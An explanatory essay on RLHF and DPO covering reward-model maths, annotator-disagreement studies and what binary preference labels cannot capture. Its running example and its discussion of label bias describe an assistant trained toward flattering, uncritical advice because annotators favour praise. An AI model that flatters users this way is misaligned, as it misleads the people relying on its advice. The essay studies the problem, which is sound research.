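# Annotator disagreement and the limits of what preference labels can express in AI alignment

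## What is a preference label, and how does it train an assistant?

A preference label records that a person compared two responses to the same request and judged one of them better. Companies that build AI assistants collect these labels in large numbers and train their models on them. The people who do the judging, mostly for pay, are called annotators. The best-known way of using their labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT's success in 2022. Annotators often disagree. An annotator also sometimes senses a flaw in a response but can't name it, and the label can't record that feeling because it holds only a choice and perhaps its strength. How much of a human judgement reaches the assistant is therefore an open question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

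An assistant starts out as a language model that has only learned to continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with two models' responses to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has had no further training, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a Llama model further trained with RLHF and other methods, answers in two sentences and stops.

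Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and it is much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. Lambert traces RLHF to the fact that people often cannot express what they prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) likewise describes the method as suited to intuitions that people give readily but struggle to formalise. The hope was that, given enough choices, a model could learn what the annotators were responding to without their having to explain it.

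### From two responses to a trained assistant

Suppose a user asks for comments on a weak business plan, which depends on getting ten thousand customers in the first year but includes no budget for finding them. Response A is warm and flattering, praises the founder's energy, and ends with a tip about the logo. Response B is plain and critical, and mentions the missing budget in its second sentence. An annotator reads both, consults the guidelines (the written instructions on what to value and how to label), and picks A. The company stores the request, the two responses, and the annotator's choice.

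That record feeds a second model, the reward model, whose only job is to give any response a single number for quality. Engineers usually build it from a copy of the assistant, with a small extra layer that outputs the number. They then adjust it until the responses that annotators chose tend to outscore the ones they rejected. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about comparisons:

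P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If the reward model gives the flattering response 1.2 and the critical one 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the formula gives a probability of about 0.69 that an annotator will choose A. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. That penalty is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B, in which case training pushes the two scores harder and in the opposite direction.

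The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one response depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same 0.69 as any other pair 0.8 apart, so a score means nothing by itself. As Lambert points out, the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. Reward models also fit the labels imperfectly. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that their best accuracy was usually 60 to 75 percent on labels held out from training.

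The assistant itself is trained without further input from annotators. It writes responses to a fresh set of requests, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Engineers subtract a penalty from the score if the assistant drifts too far from the model they started with, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it learned from. A setting called β controls the size of the penalty. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 requests for the reward model and 31,000 for this last stage. If annotators mostly choose responses like A, the reward model learns to score that manner highly, and the assistant moves toward it even on business plans that no annotator saw.

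Direct preference optimisation (DPO) cuts out the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the final stage, reward minus drift penalty, has a known best solution for any set of scores. In that solution each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by exp(score/β) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. Turn the equation round, and the score equals β times the logarithm of new probability over old, plus a term that depends only on the request. Two responses to the same request share that term, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference:

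r_A − r_B = β log(new P(A) / old P(A)) − β log(new P(B) / old P(B))

DPO uses the assistant's own probabilities in place of the scores. With β at 0.1, an assistant that has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B has an implied gap of about 0.14, which corresponds to a 0.53 chance that an annotator prefers A. Training on the label widens the gap, and adjusts the assistant most on pairs that it still ranks the wrong way round. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as RLHF or better at summarising and at single-turn dialogue. DPO also saves much of the engineering. The annotator still supplies only a choice between two responses, and DPO applies the same formula to it.

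### What the annotator can enter

Collection screens vary more than the training does. Lambert describes the main formats, which would handle the business plan as follows.

| Format | What the annotator enters | A possible entry for the business plan |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | A or B | A |
| Five-point comparison | Much better or better on either side, or a tie | A better |
| Eight-point comparison | Four grades on each side, no tie | A, by the narrowest grade |
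| Scores from 1 to 5 | One score for each response separately | A gets 4, B gets 3 |
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on one response | Thumbs up for A; B never appears |

Much of this detail is discarded before training. Anthropic's early work on its assistant Claude used the eight-point scale, but its researchers then reduced every answer to a win or loss for the reward model. The same screen had a place for notes on the conversation, but the standard Bradley-Terry penalty uses only the reward model's two scores and which response won, so the notes aren't used. Scores given to responses are also reduced to preference labels, commonly by pairing the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

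### How much training still rests on human labels

AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks now do some of the annotators' work. An AI judge is a language model that picks the better response. A rubric is a list of written criteria. A judge model checks a response against each criterion and combines the results into a score. An automatic check compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs a program against tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares rubrics with automatic checks and notes that rubrics depend heavily on the quality of the model that does the checking. Comments on a business plan have no answer key, so assessing them requires people, AI judges or rubrics.

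AI preference labels are much cheaper than human ones. Lambert puts an AI label at less than a cent and a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per request. As a rule of thumb, he calls human data noisy but low in bias, and AI data low in noise but biased. His description of AI data seems sound, but he understates the bias in human data, since his own book warns that human labels favour long answers and flattery.

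The large AI companies still pay for human preference data. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google (2026) lists human-preference data in a summary of the training data for its Gemini models, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists it. According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, though leading laboratories treat their human data as a competitive advantage. The data trade is shifting toward teaching models to complete tasks. A product head at the vendor Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026) that more than half of the company's training work involves reinforcement learning, but this is the vendor's own figure and does not include a count of preference labels.

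In two recipes from autumn 2026, human labels influence training through a reward model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had five annotators judge each pair and used the results to calibrate an AI reward model, which then did the scoring during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used no new labels. It used a public reward model and took only the requests from HH-RLHF, an older collection of human comparisons. Any preference labels used to train the public reward model still influence the result indirectly. Fewer human choices may therefore shape more of the training than they used to, and a reward model that learns from those choices can inherit their gaps.

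### Differing, erring, and having no way to say it

Designers often check labels by asking whether annotators agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who guessed would coincide part of the time. Cohen's kappa, one of the usual measures, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Ruth and Omar each judge the same 100 pairs of responses, one warm and one critical in each pair. Both choose the warm response in 40 pairs and both choose the critical one in 30, so they agree on 70 percent. In the other 30 pairs, Ruth alone chooses the warm response in 10 and Omar alone in 20. In total, Ruth chooses the warm response 50 percent of the time and Omar 60 percent. If they chose independently at those rates, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 of the pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, where 1 is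 perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If both had chosen the warm response in 90 of the 100 pairs, the agreement expected by chance would be 82 percent, so an observed agreement of 82 percent would give a kappa of 0.

Now suppose Ruth chose A and Omar chose B on the business plan. Kappa records one disagreement but not its cause.

Ruth and Omar may simply disagree. Ruth thinks a first-time founder needs encouragement to keep going, and Omar thinks the founder needs to hear the bad news before spending the savings. Both read carefully, and each would make the same choice again next week.

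Ruth may instead have made a mistake. Perhaps it was late and she skimmed, so she didn't notice the missing money and would pick B on a second reading. Her label is then label noise, meaning that it differs from what she would choose on careful and stable reflection. A slip like this is random, but a habit of picking the longer response would be systematic noise, which a reward model can learn.

Whether designers should treat the split as noise depends on the role they give annotators, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may stand in for the designers, applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Disagreement is then error, and the designers may overrule it. Annotators may instead supply evidence. Agreement is a good sign on a question of fact, but if the question is what the community thinks, a divided answer is the finding. Or annotators may have some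 authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public, in which case nobody should expect them to agree and kappa is the wrong test. The wording of the task can affect which role they play. Ruth has reason to imitate her employer if she is asked "Which best fits company policy?", but the decision is hers if she is asked which response she prefers.

Few pipelines state whether they treat annotator disagreement as noise or signal, but how they combine ratings can hint at it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes collecting ratings from five annotators and using the mean of the three that agreed most as the true label. If three annotators mildly favor a flattering response and two firmly oppose it, the two opposing ratings are dropped. That makes sense if there is one right answer and the two annotators missed it, but if they had different values, the label leaves those values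 out. Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or signal among the field's open questions.

In another case, which need not involve any disagreement, Ruth picks A because the guidelines ask for a friendly and encouraging tone, and A is the friendlier response. But something about A bothers her. Its praise would suit any plan, and she senses that the founder will be worse off for reading it, but the guidelines don't cover this and she couldn't say what is wrong. We can call this an unnamed flaw. Her label isn't a mistake, since she would choose A again under the guidelines. Omar may feel the same unease and also choose A, in which case kappa counts their labels as agreement.

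Asking Ruth again next week would catch a mistake, and asking fifty more people would show whether people's values differ in a lasting way. Neither would reveal the unease, because everyone would still have only the same two buttons to press.

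## How often do annotators disagree, and why?

Ruth and Omar disagreed over one business plan. Measuring how often annotators disagree requires several people's separate judgments of the same pair of responses. Most public preference datasets lack these, because only one person judged each pair or the publishers kept only the combined result. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets from the datasets' creators.

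In the first, MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They chose a response or declared a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. In the second, HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of those preferences was significant. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs were diverging, and in 11 percent annotators had significant preferences on both sides. The corresponding figures for HelpSteer2 were 24 and 15 percent. The usual release of HelpSteer2 leaves out much of this disagreement because its makers dropped the pairs where disagreement was high.

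These shares depend on how many people judge each pair. If each annotator has a one-in-ten chance of going against the usual choice, two annotators will split on 18 percent of pairs, three on 27 percent and four on 34 percent. Kappa doesn't change with the number of annotators in this way. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted version, which counts each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, and got 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The weighted disagreement among MultiPref annotators was therefore about 73 percent of what chance alone would produce.

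### Agreement in earlier work

Agreement has been low since human preferences were first used to train language models. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers hired annotators to pick the best of four texts. The annotators made the same choice as the researchers 38 percent of the time when judging sentiment and 46 percent when judging summaries, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers agreed with one another only about 60 percent of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). A later summarisation project gave annotators detailed instructions, regular feedback and direct contact with the researchers. Those annotators agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of comparisons between two summaries, while the researchers agreed among themselves on 73 percent.

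Two papers from 2022 report agreement rates for early chat assistants. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the annotators who produced the training data had passed a screening test and agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, which had not taken the test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time, so screening doesn't seem to have produced the agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time, which they called poor. But they had selected the crowdworkers for their writing and let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. Coyne takes this as a case of using annotators as evidence rather than as stand-ins for the designers. If guessing gives 50 percent agreement,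 the three rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26.

Some of the disagreement came from asking people to weigh helpfulness and safety at once. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave a single overall verdict agreed on 61.65 percent of pairs. When they judged the two separately, agreement rose to 69.00 percent for helpfulness and 66.53 percent for safety, but most of the disagreement remained.

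### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues read diverging pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes in four classes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
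| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, mistakes or garbled text | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have more than one cause of disagreement, so the columns add up to about 160 percent. MultiPref took some of its requests from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why disputes over safety appear in MultiPref and not in HelpSteer2.

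The examples are mostly mundane. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed numbered considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduced itself as a robust server that performs well, and the other displayed the database's command prompt and asked what came next. Both did what the user asked, but they interpreted the request differently. A third user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response objected that there are none, and the other began to list some.

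Zhang and colleagues drew up their list of causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of them then separately coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they would sort them the same way. Their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, which is moderate agreement on a strict test, since two coders had to choose exactly the same set of causes. A measure that gives credit for partial overlap was 0.68 and 0.62. The order of the causes is probably sound, but the small percentages are each based on a handful of pairs.

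Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and not from annotators' errors. Their evidence seems to support only the weaker claim that the two responses usually differed in a way sensible people could care about. It doesn't show that this difference decided the labels. One response is nearly always longer than the other, so a coder can cite length for almost any pair, including one on which a tired annotator clicked the wrong button. Coding a sample of pairs on which everyone agreed would help, because length may differ just as often among those. The "errors" row doesn't separate taste from annotator error either, because it counts mistakes in the responses. A disagreement in that row could come from an annotator who missed a false statement, which is an error, or from one who noticed it and forgave it, which is a judgement.

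The table is also limited to causes that the researchers could see and put into words, so it may misclassify disagreements over unnamed flaws. Suppose Ruth had marked down response A because its praise felt hollow, and Omar had not. A coder looking at the pair afterwards would probably have attributed their disagreement to length or taste.

### Do experts agree more?

Crowdworkers may disagree because they know too little about the subject. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, tested this with three certified psychiatrists. After practising with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist scored the same 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which of four language models had written each one. The models were responding to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction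 and other conditions.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses. The rest comes from differences between raters and from error. Values below 0.40 count as poor. The psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.295 for active listening down to 0.087 for how well a response stated the limits of an AI. Their scores were about 0.6 points from their shared average on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 points on responses about ADHD.

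In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. Expert C put cultural context first and was the strictest about limits, giving a high mark only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few responses did, so Expert C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. For Expert A, it was enough that a response recommended professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Expert A gave a 4.

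Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have resolved this. On the question of limits, though, the rubric could have produced near-perfect agreement by adding a rule that a response gets no more than 2 points unless it says it is from an AI. A could have applied that rule while thinking it wrong, so the scores would have matched and hidden an unresolved difference of opinion. A low correlation can also come from carelessness, so the evidence that these were real differences of view comes from the interviews. The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it shows that experts can differ this much, but not how often they do.

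*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), a much larger medical study with different results, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a response met a particular written criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, so there was little sign that some doctors were generally stricter than others. Missing information mattered more, with physicians disagreeing in 28.0 percent of cases when a request was ambiguous or left out needed context, compared with 13.2 percent when nothing was uncertain. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the rate was 13.4 percent, practically the same as when nothing was uncertain, perhaps because doctors can agree that a question has no firm answer.

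The form of the question may explain much of the contrast. A physician who decides yes or no on a narrow criterion has less room to apply a philosophy of care than a psychiatrist who grades empathy from 1 to 5. In HealthBench, differences between physicians and between criteria left about 82 percent of the variation unexplained, and the missing context explained only around 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Because no physician judged the same case twice, the unexplained variation could reflect careful judgement of particular cases or mistakes.

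Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied a task closer to Ruth and Omar's. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, then wrote down their criteria and explained some of their scores. The researchers tried to get a small language model to reproduce each expert's exact scores. Before any adjustment, the model matched one expert 34 percent of the time and another only 2 percent, which suggests that the experts scored very differently. When the researchers adjusted the model using an expert's background and a few examples, adding the written criteria as well made it less accurate for seven of the nine experts. On average, the adjusted models matched 36 percent of scores for technical validity but only 4 percent for innovativeness.

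Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied partly on knowledge they couldn't put into words. They may have, but an 8-billion-parameter model may also be bad at using written criteria. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, and three months later they changed most of the scores they reviewed.

### Who gets asked

Labels can also depend on whom a company hires to give them. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts using MultiPref, in which two annotators from each group judged every pair. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1 percent of pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups still reached different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent.

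Expertise can't account for all of that 9.2 percent. Four people can split two against two in three ways, so if expertise made no difference, a third of these splits would still put the crowdworkers on one side and the experts on the other. But Jha regards the figure as a minimum, because pairs on which each group agrees internally are likely to be easier.

The choice of group didn't change the ranking of the six models in the dataset, because reversals in both directions mostly cancelled out. This was partly luck, since Jha estimates a 28 percent chance that switching groups would move at least one model in a ranking of six, and 86 percent in a ranking of ten. Reward models don't benefit from this averaging in the same way, because they learn from individual pairs. Jha suspects that they learn the preferences of whichever group did the labelling, but he tested only AI judges. All three agreed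 more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

Age, culture and politics also affect what people prefer. Two of the main sources on this are DICES and PRISM. DICES contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations by people from varied backgrounds, and Jafari and colleagues note that demographic factors predicted the disagreement among them. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites it as evidence that preferences depend on the person and the context. But PRISM can't be used to calculate an agreement rate because, as Jha points out, each conversation had only one participant, so no two people judged the same thing.

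*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a study by researchers at Prolific, a company that supplies research participants. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chatted with two unnamed models at once and picked the better one. A model's rank among the 28 tested shifted by an average of 2.8 places with participants' age, 1.5 with their politics and 1.3 with their ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Participants chose their own topics, so part of the age gap may come from what people of different ages talk about.

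What people say they want from AI also differs by group. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), these differences were most consistently associated with gender, education and cultural region, and men asked for politeness less often. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found no significant effect of location, language or experience on whether people preferred safer responses, but its 57 participants were too few to rule out moderate differences. On balance, the mix of annotators seems to matter, and a company that hires mostly young annotators will probably get a different assistant than it would with a more balanced mix. But a more balanced mix changes which preferences win and does little to reduce disagreement within each demographic group.

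### Error or variation?

For decades, researchers who built labelled datasets treated disagreement as a fault. They assumed that each item had one correct label and took a majority vote to find it. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged this assumption in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), arguing that people also disagree because the material is ambiguous, the guidelines leave things out, and people differ. In 2022 Barbara Plank named the legitimate part of disagreement "human label variation". Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank go further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). They want designers of preference datasets to preserve this variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the plurality of human values, not merely because it makes models more accurate.

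The same paper accepts that some labels are wrong, and that better training or a clearer screen can reduce these errors. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, also lists errors among the causes of disagreement, alongside preferences and demographics. The share of disagreements caused by errors is hard to estimate. Xu and colleagues infer from the work of Zhang and colleagues that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but counting visible differences between responses can't establish that.

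Other evidence suggests that annotator error sometimes accounts for much of the disagreement. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support their users' ability to decide for themselves, 468 crowdworkers judged 900 responses. A typical crowdworker agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while an AI judge agreed better with the human average (0.58). When the researchers read cases where the AI and the crowdworkers differed, they tended to side with the AI and suspected that the crowdworkers had lacked time or knowledge. But the researchers were judging by their own standard, so some of what they saw as error may have been a different view of what users need.

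In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to use safety labels alone to identify why annotators disagree. They distinguish misunderstandings of the task, guidelines that are open to interpretation, and differences in values. The distinction is useful because more training helps with misunderstandings and better wording helps with vague guidelines, but a difference in values requires a decision about whose view should count.

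Their method starts from a list of 483 concepts that bear on safety, such as ammunition. A program marks which concepts occur in each text. For each annotator, the researchers then fit a simple model that predicts "unsafe" from the concepts present, and compare the results across annotators. On AI annotators, these models predicted more than 80 percent of labels. On DICES, they pointed to places where annotators had misread the instructions, and to demographic groups that prioritized different dangers. Oesterling and colleagues concede that vague wording and differing values are hard to separate, because whoever clarifies a rule often has to choose between values. The models also cannot represent an annotator's reaction to something that none of the 483 concepts captures, so such a reaction can look like random error.

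## What is lost when judgements become one label and one score?

A label also leaves out reasons that annotators could have explained. Ruth might choose response A because it is warmer, because it is better laid out, or because she thinks a discouraged founder badly needs it. The label is the same in each case. Training then turns many such labels into one score per response, which loses more information.

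### Which difference decided the choice?

Response A might be warmer and better laid out, while response B is more accurate about the budget. One or more of these three differences could have influenced Ruth's choice, which gives seven possible sets of reasons. Telling seven equally likely possibilities apart takes about 2.8 bits. A binary label carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer, and less if the answer is predictable (about 0.47 bits if 90 percent of annotators would pick A). An eight-point comparison carries up to three bits, but they only describe how much better A is, not why.

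*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because it ranks two options without describing either. Concepts such as beauty, humour and health are "thick" because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it. The paper argues that people build their preferences out of thick judgements, and that a system which learns only the ranking probably won't extend it to new cases in ways people would endorse. For example, a label showing that Ruth chose A doesn't record whether she chose it for its layout or its warmth, so a system can't tell from the label whether to use headings or praise the founder when it responds to the next business plan.

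A person can judge the same response good in one way and bad in another. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses on five qualities. Of the responses they found emotionally aware, participants also found 20.8 percent toxic and 33.5 percent stereotyped. A single overall rating would have merged these judgements.

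Defenders of simple labels have a good statistical reply. One label needn't contain the reason if thousands of labels on varied pairs contain it together. Suppose the score gap is a weighted sum of the differences between two responses:

r_A − r_B = w₁ × (difference in accuracy) + w₂ × (difference in warmth) + w₃ × (difference in layout)

If annotators pick the warmer response in 69 percent of pairs that are otherwise alike, warmth has a weight of about 0.8. If they pick the better-laid-out response in only 52 percent, layout has a weight of about 0.08. In that case, Ruth probably chose A for its warmth. A reward model can learn such weights without anyone naming the features.

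Researchers have found some readable reasons inside trained models using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features that often respond to a recognisable theme. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o described each feature from the texts that activated it. Among the features associated with human preferences, one responded to calculation and programming and another to privacy, respect and responsible communication. *SparseRM* (2025) examined preferences for truthful answers in a Google Gemma model. Four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether statements were correct, and one of these was described as "WRONG, untrue remarks".

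This evidence shows which themes are associated with preferred responses, but a theme can be associated with them without having influenced any annotator's choice. If the warm responses in a dataset are always the longer ones, a weight of 0.8 on warmth fits the labels exactly as well as a weight of 0.8 on length, or any split of the 0.8 between the two. Designers can separate such themes by building pairs that differ in one respect at a time, if they know which respects to vary. An average weight also doesn't show whether all the annotators care a little about warmth or half of them care a lot. A large set of labels can therefore reveal the reasons that most annotators share, as long as those reasons vary separately across the pairs.

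### Flaws that both responses share

Some flaws don't vary within a pair at all. Imagine that neither response asks how much of the founder's own savings is at stake. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of everything else in the two responses, and f the harm done by the omission:

r_A − r_B = (q_A − f) − (q_B − f) = q_A − q_B

If q_A is 3.0 and q_B is 2.2, the gap is 0.8 and an annotator picks A with probability 0.69, whether f is 0, 1 or 100. Ruth may notice the omission and even have a word for it, but her label stays the same.

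Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove more generally that two sets of scores represent the same preferences between assistants exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus any fixed amount for each request. The fixed amounts are harmless if every possible response to a request has a flaw, because no choice among them could remove it, but they do harm when a better response is possible and the assistant rarely writes one.

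The two responses in a comparison often come from the same assistant, so a common flaw is likely to appear in both. If a flaw appears independently in a share p of the assistant's responses, only 2p(1 − p) of the pairs will contain one response with the flaw and one without. That is half the pairs when p is 50 percent, 9.5 percent when p is 95 percent, and about 2 percent when p is 99 percent. Once a flaw appears in more than half of responses, comparisons therefore provide less information about it as it becomes more common. A reward model can still learn from the few mixed pairs, and it may apply what it learned to other requests. Pairs in which both responses have the flaw can also be informative if the flaw does more harm in one than in the other.

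Judging each response separately preserves information that picking a winner loses. In *Hidden Consensus*, a study of 20 Malaysian participants, three people marked each of three responses to a request as acceptable or not, and could reject all three. For one of the 107 requests, no response was acceptable to a majority, though a comparison would still have produced a winner. For 79 percent of requests, a majority accepted at least two responses, and picking a single winner would discard the rest. With only three judges per request, many of the discarded responses had probably been accepted by as many judges as the winner.

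Separate ratings can indicate that responses share a flaw, but they don't identify it. If every response in the data omits the question about savings, low ratings show that something is wrong, but the reward model still has no example of a response that includes the question. Engineers commonly convert the ratings into preference labels, which removes even the indication that something is wrong.

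### Who gains, and by how much?

Labels also don't record how strong a preference is. Suppose that 60 percent of founders gain 1 unit from getting A instead of B, and 40 percent lose 5 units because they spend their savings. The mean benefit of A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. Yet if each founder labels the pair, the majority label favours A, and a reward model fitted to all the labels scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the 40 percent had lost only half a unit each, the mean benefit would have been +0.4, but the labels would not have changed.

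The Bradley-Terry formula bases the size of the gap between two responses on how consistently people choose one over the other. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with fixing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the corrected version in both cases, so the formula gives both improvements the same size.

They also prove that no training method that relies only on choices can always find the best assistant, even for a single developer with clear preferences. For example, one assistant may respond better to a medical request and another to a request for a poem. Two developers may agree on which response to each request is better, though one cares mainly about the medical request and the other about the poem. Their labels are then identical, so any such method must recommend the same assistant to both, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

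*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what a reward model learns when people differ. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they were following. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its users' feedback. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the students who need the money.

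Their main theorem states that the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from the theory of voting:

Borda(a) = average, over all responses b, of the probability that a beats b

A response counts as beating itself half the time. When the reward model fits the data best, each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, apart from a small correction, so a response with more wins overall must get a higher score. Adding a third response, C, shows how this differs from majority rule. C is a clumsier version of B, and everyone likes it less than B. Sixty percent of annotators rank the three A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

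| Response | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.4 | (0.5) | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | (0.5) | 0.30 |

A beats each of the others with 60 percent of the vote, but B gets the highest score. Without C in the data, A would have led B by 0.55 to 0.45. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that RLHF inherits this known weakness of the Borda rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60 percent pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.43 and A would win.

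The Borda count amounts to averaging a response's percentile across people's rankings, where the percentile is the share of other responses it beats. It ignores how strongly each person prefers one response to another. Someone who would lose their savings and someone who would be mildly annoyed have the same influence if both put a response last. Ignoring strength can also protect people, since a rule that counted it would favour whoever had the most extreme feelings.

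The theorem assumes unlimited labels, a finite set of responses, and pairs drawn uniformly at random from that set. It also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score, with a small penalty on large scores to ensure that there is one best solution. No real reward model meets these conditions exactly. An assistant can write endlessly many related responses, and it changes while the company is still collecting labels, so the comparison with an election is only approximate.

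If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response independently, as a tired annotator's slips might, then under mild further conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by mean benefit. The two rankings can differ when the variation is attached to particular responses, like the one about Pell Grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general even unlimited comparisons aren't enough to recover the ranking by mean benefit.

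### How decisive are reward models about divided pairs?

A reward model could at least reflect division among annotators by giving the two responses similar scores. To test whether this happens, Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on the majority labels from MultiPref and measured the probability each model assigned to its higher-scoring response on held-out pairs. That probability averaged 0.786 on pairs where the annotators had agreed on a winner and 0.798 on diverging pairs.

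A small score gap did not identify diverging pairs any better than guessing. Given one diverging pair and one agreed pair, guessing identifies the diverging one half the time, while the score gap identified it 46 percent of the time. Training the reward model on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made it less confident in general, but the figure was then 44 percent. For two larger public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, the figures were 49 and 40 percent.

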